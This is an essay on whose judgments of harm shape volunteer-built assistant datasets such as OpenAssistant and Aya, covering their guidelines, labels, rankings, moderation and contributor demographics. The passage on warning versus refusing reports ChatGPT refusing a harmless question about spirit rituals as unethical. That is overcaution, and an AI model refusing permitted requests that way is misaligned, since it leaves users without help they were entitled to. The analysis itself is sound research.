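# Whose judgments about harm end up encoded in volunteer-built open assistant datasets

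## How assistant training data are made, and where judgments of harm enter

A chat assistant is a language model that people have trained to answer requests. Without this training, the model would merely continue the text it was given. Part of the training relies on examples that people wrote, labelled and ranked. Usually a company pays for this work, and the result is a contractor-labelled dataset. In a volunteer-built dataset, the prompts, replies, labels or rankings come mainly from unpaid contributors. OASST1, released in April 2023, is a well-documented example. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, although machines wrote 8,576 of the messages.

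The people who make an assistant dataset must repeatedly decide which requests the assistant should decline and which it should answer with a warning. Some of these decisions are deliberate, and others result from how the work is divided.

### From a question to a trained model

A language model straight out of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, does not reliably answer questions. If someone asks whether he can safely take double the dose printed on a packet of painkillers, the model may just as easily produce more questions of the same sort. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with text about executive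 orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

Instruction data are the first remedy. Each item pairs an example request with a reply for the model to imitate, and training makes the model more likely to produce the words of that reply. In OpenAssistant's training runs, the software adjusted the model only on the reply, not on the request. At this stage, the model can learn to warn people about painkillers only if somebody put warnings into the replies.

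Suppose three people answer the man. The first explains why the packet sets a limit, names the danger of exceeding it and suggests asking a pharmacist. The second tells him that a double dose does most people no harm. The third refuses to discuss medicines at all. This is an ethical refusal if the writer declined because an answer might hurt someone, rather than because he didn't know which painkiller the man meant, which would be a refusal for lack of knowledge. A fourth person then ranks the three replies from best to worst. Records of which replies people judged better are called preference data.

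Developers use preference data to train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to give replies a score. For each pair of replies, training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the request, y_w the reply that people preferred, y_l the other reply, r the score, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Three ranked replies yield three pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the reward model scores both replies equally, 0.13 if it scores the preferred reply two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores that reply two points lower. Once trained, the reward model scores new replies from the assistant, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the assistant directly on the pairs.

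This formula uses only the order of the replies, not the ranker's reasons. If one ranker puts the refusal last because it is useless and another because it is preachy, they provide the same information. A reply ranked first may still be bad because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. If nobody wrote a decent warning about painkillers, ranking the replies won't produce one.

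### Four sources of data

Volunteers are a rather unusual source of such material, and companies mostly use contractors. According to Lambert, the buyer and a data vendor first agree on instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor's workers then deliver the data in weekly batches. A contract worth about half a million dollars is on the smaller side.

Users of public chat sites supply votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor compares replies from two anonymous models and picks one or declares a tie. These visitors are also unpaid, but they judge replies rather than write them.

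The remaining source is other models. A developer can have a stronger model write the replies or rank them. Lambert thinks model-written replies have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data. He finds the picture more mixed for preference data, and the leading laboratories still treat their human rankings as a competitive advantage.

The person who wrote a reply may not be the one whose judgment it reflects. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that annotators' judgments guide the training, but that someone with authority over them, such as a project manager or the client, often chooses which values to prioritise. A volunteer project has no paying client, but somebody still writes its rules, and the volunteers may not follow them. Lambert lists as open questions whether paid workers apply their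 instructions or their own values, and how volunteers would compare. If a model wrote the reply about painkillers, the presence or absence of a warning indirectly reflects the judgment of the people who trained that model.

Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. OpenAssistant looks like an exception, or nearly one. Its team published the rankings, the guidelines and the collection site's software, so whose judgments went into the data is at least partly documented.

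### The OpenAssistant project

OpenAssistant began in December 2022, within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, names the founders as Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel on machine learning, said in a Super Data Science Podcast interview, *OpenAssistant* (2023), that the group wanted to replicate ChatGPT. They took their method from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT paper and saw that open developers mainly lacked the data.

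The German association LAION, whose image datasets helped make the picture generator Stable Diffusion possible, lent the project its name and legal standing. In *OpenAssistant*, a report for the German news site heise, Hahn describes LAION as the organisation behind the project and Köpf and Kilcher as the project's driving force. LAION's formal role was narrower than that suggests. Kilcher and colleagues thank it for legal input and for acting as the website's addressee. LAION's *Terms of Service*, in a copy on another organisation's installation of the software, likewise name the Hamburg association as the portal's operator and apply German law to its dealings with users.

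OpenAssistant's planning slides of 4 January 2023, *Data Collection MVP*, set out three tasks for volunteers (replying, labelling and ranking) and gave 15 January as the expected start. In one example, a user who is learning chess asks how to cheat, and the assistant's answer begins "I am a large…". A footnote marks this as a joke, presumably about ChatGPT's stock refusals. The oldest message in the later release dates from the evening of 16 January, so collection started about a day late. Kilcher (2023) announced the result in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* on 15 April.

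The project lasted another six months. Kilcher announced its end in a video of 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed* (2023), the team considered the dataset a success because others were training on it, but could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, on GitHub, a user called JuliaBonita accused the founders of keeping their community uninformed. A reply written on the team's behalf said the project closed because the founders all had other obligations and too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. Moderation includes judging harm, and it seems from both explanations that unpaid people could not keep it up indefinitely.

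The site kept collecting data until 5 November, and Köpf opened the repository for a second release, OASST2, on 24 December. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 135,174 messages in 13,854 finished conversation trees, each made up of an opening prompt and all the replies that branch from it. The finished trees in OASST1 held 92,365 messages. The OASST1 total of 161,443 also includes unfinished trees, so it isn't directly comparable with the OASST2 figure.

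### Seven points where someone judges harm

If the man with the bad back had posted his question on the OpenAssistant site, several people would have handled it, and any of them could have made a judgment about harm. Such judgments can enter other datasets at most of the same points, but different people make them.

1. Someone writes the rules. The OpenAssistant team issued guidelines, open to suggestions from contributors, under which a reply about medicine had to mention the dangers.

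2. Someone chooses the prompts. A volunteer first has to think of asking about painkillers. The guidelines told prompt writers to avoid requests that leave the assistant no choice but to refuse, so a question that announced an intention of self-harm was less likely to get in than one about a sore back. Chance played a large part as well, because a lottery decided which prompts went forward. Of the 66,497 trees in OASST1, 52,159 consisted of an opening prompt still waiting in that lottery.

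3. Someone writes the reply. The volunteer in the assistant's role decides whether to answer, to warn or to refuse.

4. Someone labels it. Other volunteers could tag a message as hate speech or sexual content, for instance, and rate it on scales such as violence. These tags and ratings are harm labels. None of them suits the painkiller case very well. The reply that calls a double dose harmless contains no hatred, sex or violence, and a volunteer who spotted the danger would have had to mark it down as inaccurate or of low quality.

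5. Someone ranks it against the other replies. Several volunteers did this for each set, and the site then combined their rankings into one. Any rule that turns several people's judgments into a single label, score or ranking is a form of aggregation, and it can hide the fact that they disagreed.

6. Someone deletes it, or lets it stand. A moderator on OpenAssistant was a volunteer with the power to delete messages or halt conversations. Moderators could delete at their own discretion, and a deletion also took down every reply beneath the message, however harmless. The team withheld deleted messages from training.

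7. Someone filters the released file. The OpenAssistant team published several versions of the data, and whoever trains a model on them selects again. Ziems and colleagues note that developers' values can enter through the way they define a filter for quality. A filter may also remove people's judgments without anyone intending it. For one of its own models, a version of the open model Falcon, the OpenAssistant team kept twenty languages, all of them European. Volunteers had also written in Chinese and Thai, and whatever they decided about medicines could not reach that model.

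### Three meanings of "encoded"

Saying that a judgment is "encoded" in a dataset can mean three things, which people easily confuse. The judgment may be in the text itself, as when a volunteer wrote a warning into a reply. It may be a label stored with the message, such as a rating for violence. Or a model may have learned the judgment from the data, which changes the replies it generates.

The OASST2 file stores the text of a message in one field, and the ratings and the number of people who gave them in separate fields. Instruction training uses the text of the replies, and reward-model training uses the rankings. As Kilcher and colleagues describe their procedure, neither uses the violence rating. A tag for hate speech or sexual content sent the message to a moderator, and the team stored the ratings on the five-point scales for later analysis and use. A harm label could therefore change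 a model only indirectly, by leading someone to delete a message or filter it out. The tags show something about what volunteers objected to, but they don't by themselves show whether any model learned to object to the same things.

The text of the replies is better evidence, since models do train on it. But a warning in a reply shows only what its writer thought proper, not whether the people who ranked the reply agreed. A developer who trains only on the top-ranked conversations, as the OpenAssistant team did for another of its Falcon models, may also have discarded the warning.

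One also can't infer from a model's behaviour who taught it to behave that way. If an OpenAssistant model warns the man about his painkillers, a volunteer may have taught it to, but the warning could equally come from pretraining or from somebody else's dataset. In the Falcon model with the twenty languages, OpenAssistant's conversations made up only about a third of the instruction examples. Hahn found that the sources the team listed for its reinforcement learning included a preference dataset from Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude. To tell whether the warning came from the volunteers, one would want to compare two models that differ only in whether their training included the volunteers' data.

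## Who the volunteers were

The main evidence about who the OpenAssistant volunteers were comes from a survey that the project's own team ran.

### The OpenAssistant survey

Kilcher and colleagues used the project's Discord chat server to announce a Google form asking about demographics, motives and satisfaction with the project. By the time they published their paper, 270 people had answered, or 2% of the roughly 13,500 contributors.

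The respondents' median age was 26, and 89.1% identified as male. (A few presumably skipped the gender question, since no whole number of people out of 270 comes to 89.1%.) OpenAssistant was the first community project for 111 respondents (41%). Another 110 had contributed to a few such projects, 44 had contributed to multiple open-source projects, and five preferred not to say. Education and familiarity with AI varied widely.

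The typical respondent was therefore a man in his twenties, quite possibly new to this kind of work, but he may not have been the typical contributor. Kilcher and colleagues warn that their method favoured people who used Discord and were active there around the time of the announcement, and they expect that active contributors were more likely to answer. Yet in discussing the dataset's limitations, they apply the 89.1% figure to "the annotators" in general.

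Had the team drawn 270 contributors at random and got a reply from each, their answers would probably have put the share of men within four percentage points of the true figure. But the respondents selected themselves, and the survey contains no information about the other 13,000 contributors. The answers alone are consistent with men making up anything from 2% to almost 100% of all contributors. The low end is absurd, but we know that from general knowledge of who frequents machine-learning forums, not from the survey.

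The answers about satisfaction also come only from people who saw the survey announcement. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, and 59% felt they could always ask the community and the moderators for help. A volunteer who had left in annoyance after a moderator deleted his replies was unlikely to see the announcement. If some people left because they disagreed with the project about what an assistant should refuse, the survey probably missed them.

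### A few people wrote much of the data

Some volunteers contributed far more than others, so even a perfect survey of them would not describe the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues' chart of contributions per user shows that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the data, though they don't give a figure. Volunteers submitted 152,867 messages, an average of about 11 each, but the distribution was so uneven that few of them may have been near that average. The team also thought some users might have entered text by automated means.

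The site encouraged heavy use by giving volunteers points for each task, with more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt, and by ranking them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

Participation is similarly uneven in other volunteer projects. *Kilonova Seekers* (2024) describes a project in which members of the public help astronomers spot short-lived events in the sky. Most volunteers classified one to ten images, while the power users classified thousands each. Most of the power users were also among the busiest participants on the project's discussion pages. If OpenAssistant was similar, an announcement on Discord would have reached the heaviest contributors especially well, and the survey might describe the people who wrote most of the data better than it describes contributors as a whole. This is only a guess, since the published results don't link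 respondents' answers to how much they wrote.

A survey of volunteers may not reflect the replies in the dataset. Suppose ten volunteers write 100 replies to questions about medicines. Nine of them write two replies each and always include a warning, while the tenth writes 82 and never does. A survey would find that 90% of contributors include warnings, but only 18% of the replies would contain one, and a model trained on them would learn mostly from the tenth volunteer.

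The general relation is

average over messages − average over contributors = Cov(n, x) / n̄

Here n is the number of messages a contributor writes, n̄ is the mean of n, and x is the share of their messages that contain a warning. Cov is the covariance of n and x, which is positive if people who write more tend to include warnings in a larger share of their messages, and negative if they tend to include them in a smaller share. In the example, the covariance is −7.2 and n̄ is 10, which gives the drop of 72 percentage points.

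If heavy contributors warn as often as everyone else, the covariance between how much people write and how often they warn is zero, and their dominance doesn't shift the average. To show that power users distorted OASST1's treatment of harm, one must therefore show both that they wrote a lot of it and that they judged harm differently from the rest. Anyone can check the first point in the released files by counting how much each account wrote, because every message carries a coded account identifier. The files don't include the account holder's age or gender.

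### English, Spanish and the effect of one YouTuber

Language is the one characteristic on record for nearly every message. The dataset card, a description that OpenAssistant published with the files, gives these counts for OASST1:

| Language | Messages | Share of 161,443 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 44.6% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 26.7% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 5.6% |
| German | 5,279 | 3.3% |
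| Chinese | 4,962 | 3.1% |
| French | 4,251 | 2.6% |
| Thai | 3,042 | 1.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2,969 | 1.8% |
| 27 other languages | 15,910 | 9.9% |

English and Spanish together account for 71% of the messages. Twenty-two of the 35 languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each, and six have fewer than 100, with Slovak last at 19. Basque has more messages than Arabic, and Hindi doesn't appear. The card's counts add up to 924 fewer messages than its total, too few to matter here. The counts also include the tens of thousands of opening prompts that never received a reply, so the shares may be somewhat different in the finished conversations, which developers mostly train on.

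Kilcher and colleagues attribute the predominance of English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source developers. For Spanish, they credit publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community, and in their acknowledgments they thank one of these figures, Carlos Santana, who runs the YouTube channel DotCSV. According to *An Open source ChatGPT*, an undated post on a personal blog, Santana made a video explaining how to take part, and Spanish speakers then overtook English speakers in the amount of data created. If so, English was well ahead again by 12 April 2023, when collection for OASST1 stopped.

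Nobody has published a count of the volunteers who came through Santana's video. Even if his viewers wrote only one in twenty of the Spanish messages, they would still have written more than twice as many as all the volunteers in Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali combined. The project was open to everyone, and Santana told his large audience about it. Spanish speakers ended up writing a quarter of the dataset, which the project had not planned.

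Some volunteers noticed the imbalance. On Reddit's machine-learning forum, a user called coconautico complained that only Spanish and English speakers had contributed so far, and appealed for people from other countries and cultures. In the same post, the user argued that companies could spread politically and culturally biased assistants, and accused OpenAI of having done so. The appeal might well have attracted people who already disliked how commercial assistants refused requests, but the survey's published results don't show whether it did.

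Language is also a poor guide to nationality. A message in Spanish may come from Madrid or Mexico City, and many people write in English as a second language.

### The Aya project

Aya, a volunteer effort organised by Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, covered a much wider range of languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages, produced over a year. It counts 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, although the companion paper, *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), gives 110 countries for the same group.

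Aya's demographic figures are better than OpenAssistant's because the team asked for gender, age range and country when people registered, rather than in a later announcement that most might never see. About 68.1% of users identified as male, a much smaller share than among OpenAssistant's survey respondents, and 28.5% identified as female. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had the most users, with 346. Volunteers in Asia made 58.8% of the contributions and those in Africa made 27.4%.

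At first, volunteers could sign in only with a Discord account. The organisers found that people in some countries couldn't reach Discord or seldom used it, so they added Google sign-in, and the number of users from several new countries jumped. This bears on OpenAssistant too, because a survey announced only on Discord is likely to miss people in some countries more than in others.

However, not everyone who registered contributed to the released dataset. Singh and colleagues report a mean of 24.75 annotators per language across 65 languages, which gives a total of 1,609. Some people worked in more than one language, so at most 1,609 individuals contributed, little more than half of those who registered. The gender and age figures describe the people who registered.

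Many languages had very few volunteers, and the median was 15 annotators per language. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer did. English had the most annotators, with 130, of whom 95 were writing in a second language. The organisers set no quotas and recruited hard, but they couldn't control who stayed. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started well but withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar.

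One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the task, entering a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the reply. The mistake had nothing to do with harm, but a volunteer with unusual ideas about which questions deserve an answer could have had just as much influence. In Somali or Sindhi, there would have been few others to balance that influence.

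### Who judged harm for Aya

Demographic figures show who could contribute judgments about harm. If one person wrote all the Zulu examples, no other Zulu speaker could contribute an idea of a proper answer. But the figures don't show what the contributors judged harmful. A 26-year-old man might write a cautious reply about painkillers or a reckless one, and it would take controlled experiments to find out whether men of that age differ on average from other people in what they consider harmful.

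Aya also shows that the people who build a dataset need not be the ones who judge harm for the resulting model. Singh and colleagues' guidelines for volunteers required correct grammar, a clear instruction, a correct answer of reasonable length, and no text from other language models. They didn't mention harm, though a volunteer could still decide for herself to add a warning or leave out a dangerous detail.

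Cohere paid people to make explicit judgments of harm. Üstün and colleagues gave annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to read the model's replies to requests with a harmful purpose, in English, Arabic and Hindi. A reply counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the purpose or proposed at least one action that brought the user closer to it, even if the details of the instructions were wrong. A refusal counted as harmless.

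Three or four annotators worked on each task. Cohere had recruited them for their languages, and they included students and people who did annotation on the side. The team wrote that it did not believe any demographic characteristics had affected the results, but it had asked no formal demographic questions and so could not check. It also could not tell whether the annotators disagreed about harm, because only one person rated each reply. The team did collect second opinions on a different task, choosing the better of two replies, where the two annotators agreed 67% of the time on average.

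These paid annotators tested the model but didn't teach it to refuse. To do that, Üstün and colleagues had an early version of Aya answer published collections of harmful requests. They put an instruction before each request, telling the model to check for "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, offensive or illegal" content or intent and, if it found any, to explain that it does not engage in such requests. A translation program put the instruction into the other languages. The team then trained a new version, Aya Safe, on the resulting refusals. By the annotators' ratings, the share of harmful replies fell from 89–90% to between 4% and 11%, depending on the language.

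Üstün and colleagues noticed that when the early model refused a request, it often said that Cohere had trained it. They concluded that it had probably learned to refuse from Command, a Cohere model that had written some of its training examples. If they are right, the people who trained Command had more influence on Aya Safe's refusals in Zulu than the one volunteer who wrote Aya's Zulu examples did.

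## What the written rules counted as harmful

Aya's guidelines for volunteers didn't mention harm. OpenAssistant's rules for volunteers, a page published as LAION's *Guidelines*, mentioned harm repeatedly. The page mostly lists dos and don'ts for each task, then defines the labels. It is good evidence of what the project wanted volunteers to treat as harmful, but not of whether they agreed with the rules or read them.

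### Prohibitions and compulsory warnings

A volunteer who wrote the assistant's reply could not:

- supply text that broke the law of Germany, the UK, the USA or the volunteer's own country of residence;
- encourage violence, the violation of a third party's rights, or paedophilia;
- give information that someone could use for self-harm, if there was "plausible suspicion" that the user intended it;
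- reveal personal information about third parties that wasn't already public.

The first prohibition left much of the judgment to legislators. Taken literally, it required a reply to be legal in every country on the list, so the strictest law prevailed. An American volunteer couldn't write Holocaust denial, which is protected speech in the United States, because it is a crime in Germany. A volunteer in Texas could write a teenager an encouraging reply about coming out as gay, but a volunteer living in Russia couldn't, because that counts as propaganda under Russian law. Few people know the law of three or four countries, so most volunteers presumably relied on their own sense of what was illegal.

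The written rules banned no subject outright. Their list did not mention drugs, weapons or hacking, and even the ban on self-harm information depended on what the writer suspected about the user.

On high-risk subjects such as medicine, law or chemistry, the writer had to describe the potential dangers, remind the reader that a language model can be wrong, and advise against acting without a professional's opinion. Even the reply that sent the man with the painkillers to a pharmacist would have broken the rules, because it didn't mention that the assistant may be mistaken.

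When a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the writer had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant. If the user insisted, the writer had to explain that the assistant has no opinions of its own. The writer still had to decide which questions were matters of opinion and which viewpoints were common. If a parent asked whether it is wrong to smack a child, an American volunteer might present two views, but a volunteer in Germany, where smacking is illegal, might think one of them encourages violence.

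LAION's *Examples*, a companion page of model conversations, shows how the warnings were supposed to work. In one conversation, a user wants help with fractal wood burning, which uses high-voltage current to burn branching patterns into wood. The assistant describes the process, warns that a single slip could be fatal and recommends safer methods that use static electricity. In another, an Ethiopian with a broken leg asks how to make a cast. The assistant urges him to see a doctor, mentions Doctors Without Borders and offers to continue with the cast if he still wants to.

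Neither reply contains the instructions the user asked for, although under the guidelines, writers could dodge a question only if it violated a guideline. Both replies also omit the compulsory reminder that a language model can be wrong. A volunteer who imitated the examples would therefore have written more evasive replies, with fewer caveats, than one who followed the rules exactly. But a volunteer who included the reminder risked having the message removed. To catch text pasted from ChatGPT, the team searched for and removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model", which is close to the reminder's wording.

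### Warning before refusing

Kilcher and colleagues took the principle behind these rules from informed consent in medicine, where a doctor explains what a treatment involves and what could go wrong, and the patient then decides. They write that they did this "rather than categorically denying large parts of request categories". They wanted the assistant to point out dangers and admit its weaknesses, such as its tendency to make things up, but still to discourage and deny requests for illegal or "highly inappropriate" content.

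A broad refusal rule would instead have the assistant decline every question about a named subject, such as drug doses. Actual rulebooks tend to combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has the model follow instructions except in specific categories that "require refusal or extra caution". The October 2025 edition also recommends giving users what they need for "their own informed decisions", as one way to limit the damage from errors such as a wrong dose. The companies and the volunteers therefore differ partly in how many categories they treat more strictly.

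The argument for informing people is that most of them ask for ordinary reasons. Someone who asks about a double dose of painkillers usually has a sore back and a packet in front of them. If the assistant refuses, they will guess, or ask someone who knows less. A refusal does the most harm where professional help is scarce, which may be the situation of the Ethiopian with the broken leg. Broad refusals also block questions that hardly anyone considers dangerous. Hahn describes how ChatGPT rejected a question about rituals for summoning spirits as unethical, while OpenAssistant's model explained that such rituals vary with culture and religion and often involve offerings of food.

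But a chat assistant is less able than a doctor to rely on consent. A doctor can see the patient and check that he is an adult who has understood the explanation, and is usually right about the facts. The assistant can't reliably check any of this, and if it has the dose wrong, the user consents on the basis of a mistake. Consent covers only the risks to the person who gives it, so a warning attached to a recipe for poison gas doesn't protect the neighbours. A rule about subjects is also easier to apply, because thousands of volunteers could probably agree on whether a question concerns medicine, even if they disagree about what makes a warning adequate.

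Much of the disagreement comes down to quantities that nobody knows very well. Let p be the share of askers who will do harm, to themselves or to others, because they got an answer. Let h be the size of that harm and b the benefit of an answer to everyone else. Answering does more good than refusing when

(1 − p) · b > p · h

If one asker in a thousand does harm, answering is better unless that harm is more than 999 times the ordinary benefit. A warning makes harm less likely among people who would otherwise make an honest mistake, but it doesn't stop people who want to cause harm and may even show them which step matters. Informed consent therefore suits painkillers and wood burning much better than poison gas, where the potential harm is enormous and the danger comes from intent.

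The OpenAssistant rules roughly follow this division, with warnings for risky subjects and prohibitions on encouraging violence. Chemistry is hard to classify because it includes both cleaning products and explosives. A volunteer who received a neutral question about explosives had to work out whether answering it was illegal in any of several countries.

### How the rules narrowed the record of disagreement

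The written rules banned prompts that force a refusal and also banned jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions), so clear refusals were scarce in the data by design. Their scarcity doesn't show that the volunteers were permissive.

Suppose ordinary users would send 1,000 requests. Every volunteer would refuse 50 of them, the volunteers would split evenly over another 100, and everyone would answer the remaining 850. If each request gets one reply, about 100 replies, or 10%, are refusals. If prompt writers leave out the 50 requests that every volunteer would refuse, about 50 of the remaining 950 replies, or 5%, are refusals, even though the volunteers' judgments haven't changed.

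Such a rule sensibly spared volunteers from composing and reading vile requests, and from writing the same refusal over and over. But it also means that a model trained on the data gets few examples of what it should decline. Kilcher and colleagues point out that whoever deploys a model can add a second one to filter users' requests. The people who build that filter then make the clearest decisions about harm.

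Volunteers who labelled or ranked messages were to judge quality by how well a message followed the guidelines, not by their personal beliefs. A labeller who thinks a machine should never give medical advice, even with warnings, would still have to rate a reply highly if it contained all the required warnings. The data would then not record her objection. If she gave the reply a low rating anyway, nobody could tell whether she objected to machines giving medical advice or thought the reply had its facts wrong.

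The rule is easy to defend, since without it the ratings on political questions might have measured the labellers' politics. But it also means that the ratings show, at best, what volunteers thought the guidelines required.

The guidelines still left rankers plenty to disagree about. Factual accuracy and helpfulness came "first and foremost", but rankers also had to mark down replies without "adequate" warnings and replies in which superfluous detail took up much of the message. Three sentences of warning after a two-sentence answer might be adequate to one ranker and superfluous to another. Rankers had to place a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones. They had no such instruction for an ethical refusal, so each ranker had to decide whether it was better or worse than a mediocre answer.

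Some of the labels also meant less, or something else, than their names suggest:

| Label | Definition in the guidelines | What it leaves open or out |
|---|---|---|
| Not appropriate | A user prompt that lacks a clear request | Offensive prompts that contain a clear request |
| Hate speech | Prejudice towards a group that the law of Germany, the UK, the USA or the labeller's country protects | Contempt for groups that no such law protects; the definition varies with where the labeller lives |
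| Sexual content | Sexually explicit content, or a request for it | Whether such content is permitted |
| Violent/harmless | Descriptions of explicit violence, or glorifying, encouraging or downplaying it | Every other kind of harm, including dangerous medical advice |

"Not appropriate" is the most misleading of these labels. Its definition covers the word "bananas" on its own but not a polite request for help with blackmail. Volunteers who relied on the label's name may well have applied it to offensive messages, especially as LAION listed both gibberish and a string of insults as inappropriate prompts. When Kilcher and colleagues compare the volunteers' labels with those of an automatic detector, they group "not appropriate" with hate speech and sexual content as a human judgment of toxicity. Anyone who counts "not appropriate" labels as objections to harm will therefore include an unknown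 number of complaints about unclear prompts.

The lists of dos and don'ts contain no ban on sexual content, so a volunteer might conclude that legal erotica was acceptable and that the sexual content label merely described it. But in the portal's terms of service, LAION prohibits entering texts that lead to "pornographic" content. Two labellers who had read different documents could agree that a story was sexually explicit and still disagree about whether it belonged in the dataset.

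### A question about assisted suicide

LAION's most useful example of how the rules work has a user ask the same question in two separate conversations. In the first, he starts by asking which European countries offer assisted suicide, and the assistant lists them. In the second, he first asks what he should do if he feels worthless. The assistant gives him some advice, including seeing a psychiatrist, and he then asks which European countries offer assisted suicide. This time the assistant says it is worried that he means to harm himself, withholds the list, and offers the number of a suicide prevention hotline.

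The information is the same in both conversations, and the user could get it by starting a new conversation. Only the evidence about his intentions has changed. Under a broad rule against discussing suicide, the assistant would have refused him both times, along with every student, journalist and worried relative who asked.

In a hypothetical case between these two, a user writes that doctors diagnosed him with motor neurone disease in the spring and that he hardly sleeps any more. He then asks which European countries offer assisted suicide. Two volunteers, Anna and Ben, have both read the guidelines carefully, and each writes a reply.

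Anna answers him. She doesn't regard a supervised medical procedure as self-harm in a country where it is legal. The request is clear, and under the guidelines she shouldn't dodge questions or hide facts to steer the user towards a conclusion. Because the subject involves medicine and law, she warns that the list may contain errors, names the risks and suggests he talk to his doctor before doing anything.

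Ben declines to answer a sleepless man with a fatal illness who has just asked where he can go to die. He finds it hard to imagine stronger grounds for suspecting intent, and the rule about self-harm makes no exception for the terminally ill or for legal procedures. He also knows that assisting a suicide is a crime in England and Wales, and he isn't certain that giving a list of destinations would be legal. So he replies with sympathy and offers a helpline number.

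Anna and Ben can each cite the guidelines against the other. A third option was to ask for clarification, which writers were supposed to do when a request was unclear. Anna and Ben could also disagree about whether that rule applies here, because the request is clear and only the motive isn't.

Telling the person who ranks the two replies to ignore personal beliefs doesn't help much. Whether assisted dying counts as self-harm is a moral question on which people disagree, and the guidelines define neither "self-harm" nor "plausible". Two rankers can therefore reach opposite results while sincerely believing that they have only applied the rules. One who reads the rule as Anna does will put Ben's reply second because it dodges the question, and one who reads it as Ben does will put Anna's second because it breaks a prohibition.

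The official example wouldn't have settled it for them either. In the fresh conversation, the assistant lists countries without any of the warnings required for medical or legal subjects, so a strict ranker would have had to mark down a reply modelled on that list.

### Who wrote the rules

Kilcher and colleagues write that "we issue" the guidelines but don't name an author. They thank volunteers for documentation, among other work, and The Decoder mentions a moderation and documentation team. An early project page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, describes the people involved as communities around two Discord servers, LAION's and Kilcher's. Members of these communities probably wrote the first drafts of the guidelines.

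The prohibitions seem to have a more legal origin. In its terms of service, LAION names the same jurisdictions as the guidelines: Germany, the United States, Great Britain and the user's place of residence. It bans "violence-glorifying" and "paedosexual" content and content that violates third parties' personal rights. Apart from the ban on pornography, this is almost the same list as in the guidelines, and some of the wording reads like a translation from German. The surviving copy of the terms is undated, so it is unclear which text came first. But LAION, a Hamburg association, gave the project legal advice, and someone thinking about its liability probably chose most of what reply writers were forbidden to write. If so, the definition of harm that the volunteers worked with was partly based on legal risk.

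Volunteers had more say over the rest of the guidelines. LAION invited them to rate each guideline in a survey, to ask on Discord when they were unsure whether a message broke a rule, and to propose changes on GitHub, the site that hosted the project's code. Contributors there submit an edited file as a "pull request", which someone with authority over the repository accepts or rejects. One early pull request, number 100 in Ecosyste.ms' *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant issues and pull requests*, proposed updating a prompting guide.

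This openness was real but favoured people who were familiar with GitHub. Kilcher and colleagues count just over 200 contributors to the repository, against more than 13,500 to the dataset, and much of the repository consists of software. A pull request also did not always start a debate. In *Process #8*, a contributor to the website's code recalls wanting more discussion of a change that the team merged very quickly. Changes to the guidelines may have been handled differently, but the same small, busy group ran the repository.

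The terms of service could not be revised in this way. LAION could amend them, and users then had fourteen days to object. If a user objected, LAION was entitled to exclude them from the portal.

No documented dispute over sexual content, safety or refusals has turned up in the repository, despite the project's size. The early threads that Ecosyste.ms lists concern the website, the database, the Discord bot and sources of data. Some discussions were long, including one of 61 comments about collecting text from Reddit. In LAION's *Issues*, the threads still open from the project's last months deal with training software and faults in the interface. The quarrel that JuliaBonita started was about poor communication.

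The repository's discussion forum opened too late to affect OASST1. GitHub numbers issues, pull requests and discussions in a single sequence, and Köpf's opening post, *Welcome to Open-Assistant Discussions!*, is number 3,334. Good First Issue's *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant* dates number 3,287 to 3 June 2023, and number 3,603 dates from 24 July, so the forum opened between those dates, at least seven weeks after collection for OASST1 had stopped. One topic in LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* is a complaint that labellers had to answer the question about spam every time, which concerns labelling but has little to do with harm.

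Safety came up in the repository as an engineering matter. In March 2023, *Reddit confessions dataset* (Shahul ES, 2023) added material for training separate safety models. Each item came with a measure of confidence in its safety label, so users could filter by "a threshold of one's own preference". Developers could therefore let whoever used the data decide how much risk was too much.

The lack of a public argument is only weak evidence that the volunteers agreed. Thread numbers in the repository run past 3,700, and an argument about refusals could be in a closed thread with an uninformative title. More importantly, LAION said that developers communicated mostly on Discord, where volunteers were also supposed to raise doubts about particular messages. If Anna and Ben had argued about the man with motor neurone disease, they would probably have done it there, and the dataset would contain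 only their replies.

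## How reviews, votes and moderators settled disagreement

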